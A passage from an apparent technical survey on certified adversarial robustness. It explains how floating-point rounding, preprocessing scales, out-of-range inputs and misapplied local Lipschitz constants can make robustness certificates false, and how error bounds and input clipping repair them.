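Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Rounding can affect both the calculated radius and the network's scores.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked the calculation of the radius. For a linear classifier, the exact radius is the distance to the boundary, $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|$. If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, the boundary lies within that radius. Their attack moves the input toward the boundary by the computed radius and then tries many neighboring floating-point values.

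Jin and colleagues' attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers, and on up to 15% for an MNIST neural network. For these figures, they measured the perturbation's length with ordinary rounded arithmetic. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the attack still succeeded, but less often.

Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix this, because the error depends on the number of features and operations. Jin and colleagues still found adversarial examples within some radii after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the lower limit of the radius is safe to report.

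Using exact fractions also prevents rounding errors in the radius, but the network itself still rounds. Murray points out that a network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding to the nearest whole number, for instance, sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1, which multiplies their distance by 500, and closer pairs on either side of 0.5 give even larger ratios. A larger constant therefore cannot repair the certificate.

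Murray tested whether this matters for the verified certifier. For normally trained networks, the false certificates had radii of at most about $2\times10^{-6}$, and a search of the test images at the usual radii found none. Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output offsets to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but float32 stores numbers near a million only in steps of 1/16, so rounding removes much of the detail in the units' original values.

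The altered network still labeled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 at radius 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. All the images involved had ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so restricting inputs to such values would not have prevented these errors.

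#### Allowing for rounding

Murray's solution is to subtract a bound on the rounding error from the margin. Let $\hat m_j(x)$ be the computed gap between the winning class and class $j$, and let $L_j$ be the Lipschitz constant of the exact gap. The certificate requires, for every $j$,

$$\hat m_j(x)-L_j\,\varepsilon-E_j(x)-E_j^{\text{ball}}>0.$$

The term $E_j(x)$ bounds the difference between the computed and exact gaps at $x$. Within the ball, the exact gap can fall by at most $L_j\varepsilon$. The term $E_j^{\text{ball}}$ bounds the difference between the exact and computed gaps at any other input in the ball. The program finds the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the existing error by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of its signals. The program also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

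The table shows certified robust accuracy in percent for float32 networks. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and used the results to tighten the error bounds. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset with two classes, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Data | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
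| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses the most because rounding error grows with the size of the input, while $L_j\varepsilon$ grows with the radius. Its inputs are about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. The new check certified nothing on the tampered networks at the usual radii.

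Murray also replaced the exact fractions in Gram iteration with 64-bit arithmetic and a proved bound on its rounding error. Computing the norms for CIFAR-10 then took 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant checked the theory, but nobody has formally verified the Python program that implements it. The error terms also depend on the software that runs the network, and they must be larger for TensorFlow because it replaces extremely small float32 results with zero.

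#### Low-precision formats

Number formats with fewer digits are faster but round more. With 16-bit numbers, Murray's method certified nothing. *LipNeXt* trains in bfloat16, which has only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to one part in 256. Its matrices are orthogonal in theory, but Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Applying Gram iteration to the stored weights would detect a matrix whose norm had risen above 1, but would not bound the rounding error while the network runs.

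Murray's program rejects any layer in which the number of inputs times the relative rounding error reaches 1. For bfloat16 this happens at 256 inputs, and the LipNeXt models above have at least 1,024 channels. Specialized hardware can reduce the error by summing 16-bit products in float32, and Murray suggests extending the theory to cover such hardware.

### Preprocessing and units

Image classifiers often subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect distances, but dividing by 0.25 multiplies them by 4. A radius of 0.5 computed for the network after this step is therefore a radius of 0.125 for the original image. When the channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one determines the step's Lipschitz constant.

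Resizing can have a similar effect. Doubling an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block doubles every L2 distance. Rounding to whole gray levels can also double a perturbation, since a change of half a level may become a change of a full level.

The scale of the pixel values matters even more. A radius of 0.5 for values from 0 to 1 equals a radius of 127.5 for values from 0 to 255. Reading a radius computed on the smaller scale as if it were on the larger one would understate the guarantee by a factor of 255, and the opposite mistake would overstate it by the same factor.

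Other data have no natural common scale. The HIGGS radius of 0.1 in the table applies after each feature has been divided by its standard deviation. For a feature with standard deviation 20, this radius allows a change of 2 in the original units.

The safest approach is to treat preprocessing as the first layer of the certified model and include its Lipschitz constant in the product of the layers' constants. Attacks should also start from the raw input, because an attack on the preprocessed image would again measure the perturbation in the wrong units.

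### Inputs outside the assumed set

A constant proved for pixel values from 0 to 1 gives no guarantee for other values that the deployed system accepts. An image file may limit values to that range, but a program that passes numbers directly to the network may not.

Suppose the gap between two scores is $g(x)=1.5-x^2$. On the interval from 0 to 1, its Lipschitz constant is 2. At $x=0.9$ the gap is 0.69, and dividing it by this constant gives a radius of 0.345. The radius is correct for inputs between 0 and 1, but at $x=1.23$, which is 0.33 away, the gap is negative and the prediction changes.

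Clipping the input to the interval from 0 to 1 fixes this problem. The model then treats 1.23 as 1, where the gap is 0.5. Clipping never increases the distance between two inputs, so the radius of 0.345 now holds for all real inputs.

The clipping has to be part of the deployed model, not just the test code, and it has to come before the normalization. With mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, normalized values run from −2 to 2, and clipping those to the interval from 0 to 1 would erase most of the image. A system can also reject inputs outside the range, which makes the original assumption true. Feeding the deployed system values such as −1 and 2 quickly checks whether either safeguard is in place.

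### A constant used beyond its region

A local constant can be correct and still give a false radius. Let the gap between two scores be

$$g(x)=1-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2).$$

Within 0.2 of $x=0$, the gap is 1 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant there is 0. Dividing the gap by this constant would give an infinite radius, but the prediction changes at $x=0.3$. The correct certificate is 0.2, the radius of the ball over which the constant was computed.

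A certificate can be wrong when a program computes a Lipschitz constant for one ball around an image, then reports the margin divided by that constant without limiting the result to the ball's radius. Using only the slope at the image itself is an extreme case, where the ball has radius zero. Murray's theorem rules out this error by requiring a constant that holds for every pair of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the image. A program can enforce this by storing each constant with the center and radius of its region, and certifying only perturbations that are sure to stay inside that region.
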